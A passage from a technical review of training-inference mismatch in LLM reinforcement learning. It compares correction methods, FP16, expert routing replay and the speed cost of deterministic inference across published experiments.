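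where $A$ is the token's advantage, meaning how much better than average its response was. The clip function keeps $r$ within a range around 1. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and a token from a good response already has a ratio above 1.2, the trainer gains nothing by raising its probability further, so the token drops out of the update.

The trainer can recompute the old probability or use the one the sampler recorded, a method Zhong and colleagues call bypass. The two values are identical when sampler and trainer agree exactly, but they differ with an ordinary sampler, and both methods then failed on the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The run with exact agreement kept its training reward at around 0.93. With recomputed probabilities, the reward fell from 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and collapsed to almost zero after step 1,665. With the sampler's probabilities, it declined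 to about 0.4 but stayed above zero.

Suppose the sampler gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the trainer gives it 0.5 at the same weights. If the trainer recomputes the old probability, the ratio of new to old probability at the first update is 0.5/0.5, or 1. GRPO then treats the sample as on-policy, although the token appears 40 percent of the time instead of 50 percent. Zhong and colleagues found that the resulting distortion differed between tokens with positive and negative advantages, so it had a consistent direction and did not average out.

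The KL divergence between the current and old policies, which teams often monitor for signs of trouble, also failed as a warning. With recomputed probabilities, it stayed almost flat for the first 700 steps, while the reward was already falling. Both policies' probabilities come from the trainer, so the KL divergence doesn't show a disagreement with the sampler.

If the team uses the sampler's number, the ratio is 0.5/0.4, or 1.25. That is the correct importance ratio, but it's outside the clipping range before any weight has changed. If the token belongs to a good response, GRPO ignores it. *IsoExec* (Jiang, 2026) cites an extreme case from the AI company Fireworks. In a training run for the model GLM-5.2, the sampler and trainer diverged by about 0.013, clipping discarded roughly 45 percent of the tokens, and the reward collapsed at around step 20. A run with bitwise agreement had no clipped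 tokens and stayed stable.

Zhong and colleagues give another reason why bypass failed. The trainer computes weight updates using its own arithmetic, so an update that raises a token's probability in the trainer may not raise it in the sampler. They checked this over the first 10 steps of a run on grade-school math. The log probabilities of 17.3 percent of tokens moved in the wrong direction given their advantage, while with VeXact all of them moved in the right direction. This makes the explanation plausible, but 10 steps can't establish that these errors caused a decline over hundreds of steps.

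### The corrections that matched the exact run

Zhong and colleagues used VeXact as a reference to test how close a correction comes to having no mismatch. The most successful combination had two parts, both based on a correction ratio: the trainer's old probability divided by the sampler's.

The first part is truncated importance sampling, with the correction ratio capped at 2. In the example, the correction ratio is 1.25. Multiplying it by the recomputed GRPO ratio of 1 gives the right importance ratio, 1.25, without pushing the token out of the clipping range. The second part adds up the mismatch over a response and rejects the response if the total is too large. With both parts, the training reward closely followed that of the exact run.

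Rejection worked less well when the researchers based it on GRPO's ratio. That ratio also changes as the policy learns, so a response can be rejected just because the trainer has updated the policy since the sampler generated it.

This experiment weakens the case that reinforcement learning requires exact agreement, since an ordinary sampler did nearly as well once the team had chosen the correction carefully. It also shows that exact agreement is useful as a reference, because without VeXact the researchers would not have known which correction came closest to mismatch-free training. A team that tunes its thresholds by watching the reward has no such reference.

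### Rounding and old weights

VeXact's comparison covers samplers that receive the trainer's new weights after every batch. In asynchronous training the sampler also falls behind, and Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, studied the two sources of mismatch separately. They run the trainer once more with the sampler's old weights. If $q$ is the sampler's probability for a token, $p_{\text{old}}$ the trainer's at the old weights and $p$ the trainer's at the current ones, then

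$$\log\frac{p}{q} = \underbrace{\log\frac{p}{p_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{policy lag}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{q}}_{\text{numerical discrepancy}}$$

Suppose the sampler gives a token a probability of 0.50, the trainer gives it 0.49 at the old weights, and training has since raised the trainer's probability to 0.60. In log probability, the numerical discrepancy is −0.02, the policy lag is 0.20, and the total difference is 0.18.

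The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They used four samplers. The first ran in 16-bit precision with current weights and served as the on-policy reference. The second stored its numbers in 8 bits. The third kept the initial weights for all 40 training steps, and the fourth combined 8-bit storage with the initial weights.

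Li and colleagues judged each correction by how far the trained model ended up from a model trained on-policy. Two on-policy runs also differ from each other because they draw different samples. The researchers call the average KL divergence between two such runs the noise floor and divide every result by it. A deviation of 1 therefore means that the corrected model is no further from an on-policy model than another on-policy model would be.

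The table gives the deviation and the test accuracy, in percent, for the smaller model after 40 steps. Its accuracy before training was 8.2 percent.

| Method | 8-bit: deviation | 8-bit: accuracy | Old weights: deviation | Old weights: accuracy | Both: deviation | Both: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy training | 1.0 | 46.5 | 1.0 | 46.5 | 1.0 | 46.5 |
| No correction | 12.7 | 26.4 | 345 | 0.2 | 107 | 0.2 |
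| Importance sampling | 0.7 | 43.2 | 4.5 | 20.9 | 3.9 | 27.1 |
| Score centering | 0.8 | 46.5 | 31.7 | 12.2 | 28.1 | 18.4 |
| Importance sampling with centering | 1.1 | 46.0 | 2.1 | 32.0 | 2.6 | 30.5 |
| Discrepancy-lag correction | – | – | 1.9 | 31.7 | 2.2 | 30.3 |

With the 8-bit sampler, the corrections kept the model at the noise floor, and score centering matched the on-policy accuracy of 46.5 percent, but no correction got above 32 percent with old weights. The test used only 64 problems, with eight answers to each, so a gap of a point or two means little, but chance is much less likely to explain a gap of 14 points. Li and colleagues describe the missing accuracy as progress that the corrected runs had not yet made, so the models with old weights had not necessarily failed.

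The numerical mismatch from the 8-bit sampler stayed near 0.02 nats per token throughout, so it biased every update by about the same amount, and centering removed most of that bias. The mismatch from policy lag grew about a hundredfold. This lag comes from the trainer's own updates, so any bias left after correction affects the next update and makes the next lag larger.

Importance sampling can interrupt this loop, but only while the ratios stay moderate. Li and colleagues set the limit where the effective sample size falls below half the batch. If the lag were normally distributed, this would happen at an average lag of −0.35 nats per token. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, a few tokens had very large ratios, and the limit came at −0.15, on step 11. The model left the noise floor at that step, and its accuracy fell from 33.4 percent before training to 0.5 percent at the end.

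Their own method, the discrepancy-lag correction in the last row, centres the numerical part, clips the lag part and sends the sampler new weights whenever the effective sample size falls below half. On the larger model it reached 51.9 percent, compared with 57.6 percent for on-policy training. Each run refreshed the sampler only once in 40 steps. Importance sampling with the same refresh rule averaged 36.6 percent, because one of its three runs collapsed.

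Without the refresh, two of the three runs with the new method ended up worse than the untrained model. Their deviation stayed at the noise floor because the researchers measured it on text generated with the old weights. The trainer had moved towards tokens that the old weights almost never produced, so the samples contained hardly any of them, and reweighting those samples could not correct the behaviour.

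The main results come from small experiments, with models of at most 1.7 billion parameters, 40 steps, one kind of puzzle and answers of at most 377 tokens. Importance ratios become less stable as answers get longer, so the corrections could fail sooner in ordinary reasoning tasks. Never updating the sampler's weights is also a severe test at this learning rate. Ritter and colleagues, who changed the training objective to suit old samples, trained successfully with lags of 100 updates or more. Li and colleagues' results therefore show the limits of these particular corrections under a large lag, not a general limit on asynchronous training.

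### How much mismatch distillation tolerates

The amount of agreement that training needs also depends on what the model is learning from. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own responses and a fixed teacher model scores every token. The advantage of a token is

$$A_t = \log p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t) - \log p_{\text{student}}(y_t)$$

with both probabilities conditional on the text so far. Once the student matches the teacher, every advantage is zero and the updates stop, whichever tokens the sampler happened to draw. In reinforcement learning a correct response keeps its reward however good the model already is. The pushes towards different correct responses cancel out only if the sampler draws each response as often as the trainer's policy would.

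Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?*, distilled a 7-billion-parameter model for 200 steps with samplers that used fewer bits, older weights or added noise, and measured each mismatch in nats per token. An ordinary vLLM sampler had a mismatch of 0.0008. They decided beforehand to count a run as failed if the student's final divergence from the teacher was at least 20 percent larger than after ordinary training and a statistical test confirmed the difference.

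Every run with a mismatch up to 0.184, about 230 times the ordinary level, passed. Two runs at about 0.39 failed narrowly, with a divergence 23 percent larger. Three samplers that used low precision in every layer had mismatches of 0.56 to 0.68 and did much worse.

The researchers then trained the same model by reinforcement learning with three of the samplers that had not broken distillation. REINFORCE broke down with all three. Even the mildest, with about 12 times the ordinary mismatch, lowered its accuracy on new problems by 63 points. GRPO did not break down with that sampler, but it did at about 60 times the ordinary mismatch. The researchers tried score centering in one setup per method, and it prevented the failure both times. Neither method had measurably improved the model by step 100 even with the ordinary sampler, so this comparison shows when training breaks down but little about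 how well it works.

Distillation has limits too. As the student approached the teacher, the error from the mismatch shrank more slowly than the useful part of the update. With moderate noise, the ratio of the error to the update rose from 0.93 before training to 1.88 at step 200. Score centering and truncated importance sampling did not help. They correct the choice of each token, but part of the error came from the sampler reaching different partial responses. Yu and colleagues estimate that correcting this by reweighting whole responses would take about $10^{27}$ responses for each effective sample.

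The limit also varies from model to model. With a mismatch of 0.36 to 0.39, a 1.5-billion-parameter student ended up more than five times as far from its teacher as after ordinary training. The number of bits doesn't predict the mismatch either. In the 7-billion-parameter model, storing the attention cache in 8 bits produced an estimated mismatch of 0.52 nats, but keeping just the first layer's cache in 16 bits reduced this to 0.0037.

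A team can estimate the mismatch before training by generating a few responses with the sampler that uses less compute and scoring the same tokens with an ordinary one. Yu and colleagues checked six setups in 24 minutes on one GPU, while a training run took almost six hours on eight GPUs. All eight predictions they fixed in advance were correct, although none of the setups was close to the boundary. The mismatch grew during training to as much as 1.68 times the estimate, so a team using this check needs a generous margin and should keep measuring.

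### More precise numbers

Some teams try to reduce the mismatch at its source rather than eliminate it. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the mismatch to the BF16 number format, which rounds eight times more coarsely than FP16.

BF16 became standard because it can represent a far wider range of values than FP16, in which very small gradients round to zero. The standard remedy, loss scaling, multiplies the loss by a large number before the trainer computes the gradients, then divides the gradients by the same number. Qi and colleagues argue that the wide range matters less in reinforcement learning because earlier training has already stabilized the size of the model's weights.

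In one test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model answered competition math problems, and the trainer recomputed the probability of every token. The sampler's and trainer's probabilities agreed much more closely in FP16 than in BF16, while the model's test scores were about the same in both formats. The paper also reports faster and more stable training with FP16 for several algorithms, two software frameworks, and both dense and mixture-of-experts models.

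Two of their arguments also apply to exact agreement. The first is that many implementations of importance sampling need an extra forward pass to recompute the old probabilities. If a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, the extra pass is a quarter of the trainer's compute. The second is that a correction improves the policy as the trainer computes it, but users get answers from an inference engine, whose probabilities are slightly different. The weights that are best for the trainer may not be best for the engine, and no correction to the updates can change that. Exact agreement solves this second problem only if the company also deploys the model on the engine it used for sampling.

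Switching to FP16 is easy to try, but the evidence doesn't show that it removes the problem in general. In Zhang and colleagues' learning-rate study, it did not prevent a collapse. In the comparison of corrections on three mixture-of-experts models, it added at most 0.3 points to the accuracy of uncorrected training.

The sampler and trainer also have to use the same numerical precision. *Defeating the Trainer-Generator Precision Mismatch in TRL* (Dirhoussi, Gallouédec and colleagues, 2026) describes a toy task that rewards a small model more for shorter answers, so the best policy is to stop at once. Any working algorithm should learn this within a few steps, but the paper's algorithm did not when run with the training library's default of 32-bit numbers.

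### Replaying the choice of experts

Mixture-of-experts models need a further fix because the sampler and trainer can send the same token to different experts. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang et al., 2025) compared the experts that the sampler and trainer chose when running Qwen3-30B-A3B on 2,048 math problems. About 10 percent of the individual choices differed, and 94 percent of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer.

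Rollout routing replay records which experts the sampler used for each token and makes the trainer use the same ones. The trainer still calculates the weight of each chosen expert itself, so it can keep learning how to route tokens. Replay cut the KL divergence between sampler and trainer from 0.0015 to 0.00075, close to the 0.00064 of a dense model, and made large disagreements about ten times rarer. It slowed training by 3.45 percent.

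In one of Ma and colleagues' setups, GRPO without replay crashed at step 120. They report that replay prevented such collapses and improved the results. However, GSPO, a related algorithm that uses one ratio for the whole response, did not crash in the same setup even without replay.

Zheng, Dang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* that replay may also introduce a bias, because the model being updated uses the sampler's experts, which may differ from those it would otherwise select. They find it hard to say whether the benefits outweigh this bias.

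### Exact runs in practice

vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes how the developers of vLLM and TorchTitan, a PyTorch training system, worked together to make the trainer's arithmetic match the sampler's. They checked every kernel that the two systems use to compute token probabilities. They then used vLLM's kernels in TorchTitan and wrote the matching backward passes, which an inference engine doesn't need.

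The vLLM team trained Qwen3-1.7B on grade-school math for 100 steps. When the sampler and trainer agreed exactly, the model learned in fewer steps and reached a higher reward than when the sampler used different kernels. The exact run was also 2.4 times slower. The ordinary run could have done about 240 steps in the same time, so the advantage per step doesn't show that exact agreement saves time. The sampler and trainer also took turns on a single machine, which the team acknowledges is uncommon in large training runs.

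Some of that slowdown came from unoptimised software. PyTorch's *torch.compile for TorchTitan RL* (2026) describes a later version that adds compilation, and lists numerical agreement between the sampler and trainer as a feature. Sampling time fell from 262 to 5.4 seconds and training time from 157 to 17.1 seconds. These figures compare the software with its earlier version, so they don't measure how much exact agreement slows sampling and training compared with an ordinary system.

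The trainer and sampler usually split a large model across GPUs in different ways, so the kernels also need a fixed order for combining partial sums across GPUs. Some newer models replace part of attention with a running summary of the text. Trainers compute this summary in chunks, while samplers update it one token at a time, and the two methods round differently. Jiang and the SkyRL team have the trainer compute the summary at the start of every chunk, then apply the token-by-token method inside all the chunks at once. The sampler resets its summary to match the trainer's at the end of each chunk.

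These changes brought the two systems into very close agreement on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with such layers. Each training step took 25 percent longer, and reward did not improve meaningfully over 50 steps.

That result is compatible with the VeXact experiment, in which the 30-billion-parameter model began to collapse only after step 280. A team that plans a short run may not benefit from exact agreement, and a 50-step test could miss a later collapse. The 200-step runs by Yu and colleagues could also have missed one. In those runs, REINFORCE broke down at around 12 times the ordinary mismatch, but Zhong and colleagues saw failures at the ordinary level in longer runs.

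### Choosing between exact agreement and correction

Exact arithmetic cannot remove policy lag. In the earlier example, exact kernels would change the sampler's probability from 0.50 to 0.49, but the trainer would still give the token 0.60. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the 16-bit sampler with old weights had a numerical discrepancy below 0.001 nats, but its best result was still 14 points below on-policy training. Only newer weights reduce the lag, and sending them more often gives up some of the time that asynchronous training saves.

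Sampling with old weights can cause little mismatch. In the distillation runs, weights up to eight versions old produced a mismatch of only 0.0028 nats per token, because each update changed the model very little. The effect of old weights depends on how far the policy has moved, which depends on the learning rate as well as the number of updates. Even synchronous GRPO with exact kernels becomes slightly off-policy after the first update from each batch, and the VeXact runs remained stable with four updates per batch.

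A sampler that runs at lower precision than its trainer to save time also differs from it by design. A team could make the two agree by running the trainer at the same low precision, but a team that wants to keep a 16-bit trainer has to tolerate or correct the difference.

The case for exact agreement is therefore strongest in a long synchronous run where the sampler and trainer use the same precision and the team applies no correction, especially with a mixture-of-experts model. None of these experiments shows that training needs exact agreement once a suitable correction is in place. Importance weighting was enough in the Thinking Machines Lab run, as was truncation with rejection for Zhong and colleagues, and score centering in the Countdown runs with the 8-bit sampler. In each case the researchers knew the correction had worked because they could compare it with an exact or on-policy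 run.

Teams that train asynchronously can also use exact agreement for testing. If the numerical discrepancy is zero, any ratio other than 1 must come from old weights or a bug. If any ratio still differs from 1 after a developer sends the sampler the trainer's current weights, the software has a bug.

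## What deterministic inference costs

Exact reruns, strict regression tests and exact agreement between sampler and trainer all need an engine whose results don't depend on the batch. Such engines are slower than ordinary ones. Published measurements of the slowdown range from 4 percent to more than tenfold. The range is wide because the tests used different models, hardware and loads, and because some engines use the GPU much better than others.

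### Idle cores and slower kernels

A batch-invariant engine has to divide up its sums the same way for every batch, so its method suits some batches badly.

Thinking Machines Lab gives an example from matrix multiplication. A kernel typically cuts the result matrix into tiles of 128 by 128 numbers and gives each tile to one core. A result of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers makes only 64 tiles, so 50 of the 114 cores on one version of Nvidia's H100 GPU would sit idle. An ordinary library can split each sum between two cores, a technique called split-K, to give every core work. A batch-invariant kernel can't switch to split-K just for small batches.

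With small batches, each core also does unnecessary work. A hardware instruction that processes 256 rows at a time does eight times the necessary arithmetic for a batch of 32, but a batch-invariant kernel can't switch to a smaller instruction.

Larger batches give every core enough work, and the main slowdown comes from giving up the fastest kernels. The lab's own matrix multiplication kernel was about 20 percent slower than cuBLAS, Nvidia's standard library. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger gap when running the lab's kernel on matrices from Llama-3.1-8B. The kernel peaked at 194 trillion operations per second, while cuBLAS reached 527 trillion. The paper attributes the gap to the lack of split-K and to newer hardware features that the kernel doesn't use. Only the lack of split-K follows from batch invariance, so better engineering could recover some of the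 lost speed.

### The first deterministic modes

Thinking Machines Lab timed its deterministic version of vLLM by requesting 1,000 answers of 90 to 110 tokens from Qwen3-8B on one GPU. Ordinary vLLM took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55, and a better attention kernel cut that to 42. The lab had not yet put much effort into making it faster.

LMSYS then tested SGLang's deterministic mode with the same model on an H200 GPU, using 256 requests. The table shows the percentage increase in running time with deterministic mode for three attention kernels and three text lengths.

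| Attention kernel | 1,024 tokens in, 1,024 out | 4,096 in, 4,096 out | 8,192 in, 8,192 out |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashInfer | 43 | 46 | 24 |
| FlashAttention 3 | 27 | 30 | 36 |
| Triton | 55 | 45 | 45 |

LMSYS reports an average slowdown of 34.35 percent from deterministic inference, but the average rises to 39 percent when the omitted Triton result is included. Neither figure is directly comparable with Thinking Machines Lab's 61.5 percent, although LMSYS presents its 34.35 percent as an improvement, because the two tests used different engines and very different text lengths.

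LMSYS had also turned off the cache that reuses earlier prompts, because two of the three attention kernels did not yet support it in deterministic mode. A service that relied on this cache would slow down more with those two kernels than the table shows.

Some papers report lost throughput (tokens processed per second) instead of extra time, which makes the same slowdown look smaller. Gond and colleagues found that an early version of SGLang's deterministic mode cut throughput by 24 to 36 percent on eight workloads with Llama-3.1-8B, which means the same work took 32 to 56 percent longer.

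### Two identical training runs

LMSYS also worked with the developers of slime, a reinforcement learning framework, to make whole training runs repeatable. Two separate runs with Qwen3-8B produced identical training curves.

Repeating a training run requires a deterministic trainer as well as a deterministic sampler. The developers had to return to an older attention kernel whose backward pass is deterministic, and fix the way the GPUs combine their results. The 34 percent figure covers only inference, not any time lost in the trainer. According to Thinking Machines Lab, one widely used backward pass for attention avoids atomic adds by doing 40 percent more arithmetic.

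Identical curves don't show that the sampler and trainer agree, and LMSYS listed exact agreement between them as future work. It recommended the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility, and hoped to bring the slowdown below 20 percent.

### Larger models and newer engines

More recent tests on larger models found much bigger slowdowns. *Detent* compared a 2026 development version of SGLang with vLLM 0.26.0, running Llama-3.1-70B and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B on four H100 GPUs. SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.59 to 6.34 times as long per output token as its ordinary mode, depending on the workload. vLLM's took 2.83 to 10.3 times as long.

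Both modes use one conservative kernel for each operation. They never split the attention sum, even for long documents. They also use one fixed configuration for the experts and a slower way of summing results across GPUs.

The highest figures probably also include time that requests spent waiting. On five multi-GPU setups, one step of text generation took only 1.36 to 2.00 times as long in SGLang's deterministic mode as in its ordinary mode. But some of the tests sent requests as fast as the ordinary engine could handle them, and a slower engine falls behind at that rate. Gond and colleagues saw the same effect with their smaller model. SGLang's deterministic mode raised the median response time from 2.15 to 4.64 seconds at 12 requests per second, and from 2.84 to 10.6 seconds at 18 requests per second.

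Detent avoids most of this slowdown by keeping fast kernels. Many of these kernels are batch-invariant as long as the engine doesn't change their settings from batch to batch. For Llama-3.1-70B, the program that configures attention returns 26 values, and only three depend on the batch. Detent finds the values that must be held constant and picks the fastest settings for the expected traffic. With settings tuned for each load, it took 4% to 17% longer per token than the ordinary engines.

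This is good evidence that most of the slowdown in current deterministic modes is avoidable, although the researchers were testing their own system against its rivals. The speed depends on predicting the traffic correctly, because a run with settings tuned for a different type of workload could take 4.17 times as long. Outputs are repeatable only while the settings stay the same, so a team that retunes the engine has to keep the old settings to reproduce earlier outputs.

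At least one major developer has built determinism into its own systems. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on DeepSeek's V4 models, describes batch-invariant and deterministic kernels for both training and inference. DeepSeek considers their overhead minimal, but it is assessing its own software. The company was writing many new kernels anyway, because its model design would otherwise have needed hundreds of small standard operations. A company that serves other developers' models with standard kernels would have to replace working software.

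### Different GPU counts and higher precision

Batch-invariant kernels alone don't give identical results on different numbers of GPUs, because in some layers each GPU computes part of every sum. For example, a single GPU might add eight terms from left to right, while two GPUs would each add four and then combine their totals.

*Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* solves this by always adding in the same tree pattern. The kernels add the eight parts in pairs, then add the pairs into two halves, then add the halves. Two GPUs can each compute one half, and four can each compute one pair, but the additions are the same.

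The researchers ran Qwen3-8B on competition math problems with 12 combinations of GPU count and batch size. Ordinary kernels produced an average of 12 different outputs per problem, and batch-invariant kernels produced 7.9. With the tree pattern added, all 12 combinations gave the same output for each problem.

In tests on four H20 GPUs with a batch of 64 requests, batch-invariant kernels added 10 to 33 percent to the running time, and the tree pattern added another 5 to 30 percent of the original time. The total overhead was 22 to 63 percent. The researchers had not optimised their matrix multiplication kernel, which reached only 63 percent of the speed of cuBLAS.

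The tree pattern is most useful in reinforcement learning, where the sampler and trainer often split the model differently. In a test with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the sampler used four GPUs for each copy of the model and the trainer did not split its sums. After training, the model solved 73 percent of grade-school math problems when the two systems agreed exactly, 68 percent with batch-invariant kernels alone and 60 percent with ordinary kernels.

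Computing in higher precision, such as FP32, is another way to get similar results on different setups, but FP32 uses about twice as much memory as BF16. Yuan and colleagues developed LayerCast to reduce that memory use. It stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits one layer at a time, just before the engine uses them. LayerCast uses 34 percent less memory than full FP32, or roughly a third more than BF16. All the arithmetic is still in FP32, so its speed is probably closer to FP32's than BF16's.

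Across six combinations of GPU count and batch size, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 43.3 percent on AIME'24 every time with LayerCast, while its scores with BF16 ranged from 36.7 to 53.3 percent. LayerCast reduces rounding errors but doesn't fix the order of addition, and up to 3.4 percent of outputs still differed between setups. It is therefore better suited to comparing benchmark scores than to tests that require every token to match.

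### Checking only the requests that need it

In SGLang's deterministic mode, every request in a batch goes through the slower kernels, even if only one user needs a repeatable answer. Gond and colleagues measured a total of 845 tokens per second for ten ordinary requests running together, and 931 with an eleventh. When the eleventh request had to be deterministic, the total fell to 415.

The LLM-42 system generates every answer with ordinary kernels and checks only the answers a user has marked as deterministic. The check recomputes a fixed number of recent tokens in a single pass. Every pass has the same shape, so the kernels add numbers in the same order whatever else the server is doing.

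Suppose the check covers 32 tokens and the 20th doesn't match. The engine keeps the first 19, uses the checked version of the 20th and generates the last 12 again. The user sees only checked tokens. The engine also replaces the cached representations with those from the check, since small errors in the cache could change later tokens.

The method is fast because a GPU can check existing tokens in parallel and because mismatches are rare. More than half of the requests needed no correction. Longer checks use the GPU more efficiently but waste more work after a mismatch. With 32-token checks, the engine regenerated 6.8 percent of its output, compared with 46 percent for 256-token checks. LLM-42 gets much of the efficiency of long checks by checking short stretches from several requests together.

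In the test where one request in 11 had to be deterministic, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, about 2 percent fewer than the ordinary engine. When every request had to be deterministic, it was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of the eight workloads.

Gond and colleagues measured speed only with an 8-billion-parameter model. Their prototype pauses all requests during a check. It also can't reuse the cache from earlier turns of a conversation, so chatbots and agents could need much more computation. In the chat traffic used to test Detent, about 64 percent of the tokens in each prompt repeated the previous turn.

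### What a slowdown does to a fixed budget

Suppose an evaluator has a fixed amount of GPU time, and each sample takes $c$ times as long on a deterministic engine. The evaluator can collect only $1/c$ as many samples, so the standard error from random sampling is $\sqrt{c}$ times as large. In the Thinking Machines Lab test, $c$ was 42/26, or 1.62, which means 38 percent fewer samples and a 27 percent larger standard error.

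When the evaluator compares two models, coupled generation can make up for this loss. It multiplies the variance of the difference by $1-r$, where $r$ is the correlation between the two models' scores. The slowdown multiplies the variance by $c$. The deterministic comparison is more precise than an ordinary one with separate draws only if

$$c(1-r) < 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r > 1 - \frac{1}{c}$$

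For the Thinking Machines Lab slowdown, $r$ has to be above 0.38.

This comparison favours determinism, because an ordinary engine that accepts seeds can also share draws. If the ordinary engine already achieves a correlation of $r_0$, the deterministic one has to achieve

$$r > 1 - \frac{1-r_0}{c}$$

The table shows both thresholds for three slowdowns, and the last column uses $r_0 = 0.4$. It uses Detent's highest time per token to represent the time each sample takes.

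| Slowdown | Fewer samples | Increase in standard error | Correlation needed against separate draws | Correlation needed against shared draws on an ordinary engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.62 (Thinking Machines Lab) | 38% | 27% | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| 1.34 (SGLang, LMSYS) | 26% | 16% | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| 1.17 (*Detent*) | 15% | 8% | 0.15 | 0.49 |

The savings that Benz and colleagues found when they compared related Llama models correspond to correlations of 0.4 to 0.75. At those correlations, coupling would offset any of these slowdowns if the alternative were separate draws. For the longer answers that Zhang, Yue and colleagues studied, the correlations were only about 0.23 to 0.31, which is too low to offset a slowdown of 1.62 and only sometimes enough to offset SGLang's.

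When an ordinary engine already uses shared random draws, a deterministic engine can make up for its slowdown only by preventing near-ties from flipping, which raises the correlation between the two models' results. This is most likely to be enough when the models are almost identical. If the ordinary engine achieves a correlation of 0.9, a deterministic engine that takes 1.62 times as long needs only 0.94 to make up for the extra time.

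The slowdown matters less when most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of questions. In the earlier example of a 400-question benchmark, the data variance was 0.16 and the prediction variance 0.09. With 16 samples per question, the standard error is 2.03 percentage points. A slowdown by a factor of 1.62 leaves time for about 10 samples per question in the same period, which raises the standard error to 2.06 points.

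### Tests, training runs and public services

The slowdown is small enough for a regression test. By Thinking Machines Lab's timings, comparing 1,000 short answers with stored copies takes 16 seconds longer on the deterministic engine. The same test would raise false alarms on an ordinary engine. In the tests for Detent, changing only the load changed ordinary SGLang's answers to 33 of 1,319 grade-school math problems.

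Rerunning a single failure also takes little compute, but the rerun can match the original only if the original engine was deterministic too. A safety tester can turn on the deterministic mode before testing starts, but a public service doesn't know in advance which answers will cause trouble, so it would have to accept the overhead on every request.

Recording the conditions of each request might be cheaper. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* reports that ordinary engines gave bitwise identical results when the inputs, hardware, software, number format and number of GPUs stayed the same. According to Gond and colleagues, most standard kernels give a request the same result whenever the total batch size is the same. An investigator might therefore be able to recreate a failure by filling the batch with dummy text instead of other users' conversations. The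 service would have to log the batch size at every step, and the method would fail if the lengths or contents of the other requests also affected the result.

Deterministic inference is harder to justify in training because the slowdown applies to hundreds of thousands or even millions of responses. If sampling takes 70 percent of the training time, as it did for Yao and colleagues, SGLang's average slowdown makes the whole run 24 percent longer. If sampling takes 1.62 times as long, the run becomes 43 percent longer. Score centering changed training times by no more than 1 percent.

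The extra time could still be worthwhile if it prevented a collapse. If a collapsed run has to be restarted from scratch, a run that avoids collapse but takes 24 percent longer breaks even when about one in five ordinary runs would collapse. This advantage disappears if a correction already prevents the collapse. The slowdown from exact agreement may also shrink. The exact run with vLLM and TorchTitan took 2.4 times as long as an ordinary one, but a full training step with Detent reportedly takes at most 1.18 times as long.

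A public service gains the least from deterministic inference, because few of its users will compare two answers token by token. If a deterministic mode cuts throughput by 36 percent, the company needs 56 percent more GPUs for the same traffic. Gond and colleagues suggest that the cost and engineering effort may explain why most deterministic inference is still limited to debugging and verification. If evaluators and auditors make up a small share of the traffic, a system like LLM-42 would let a company offer them repeatable answers without slowing other users much.
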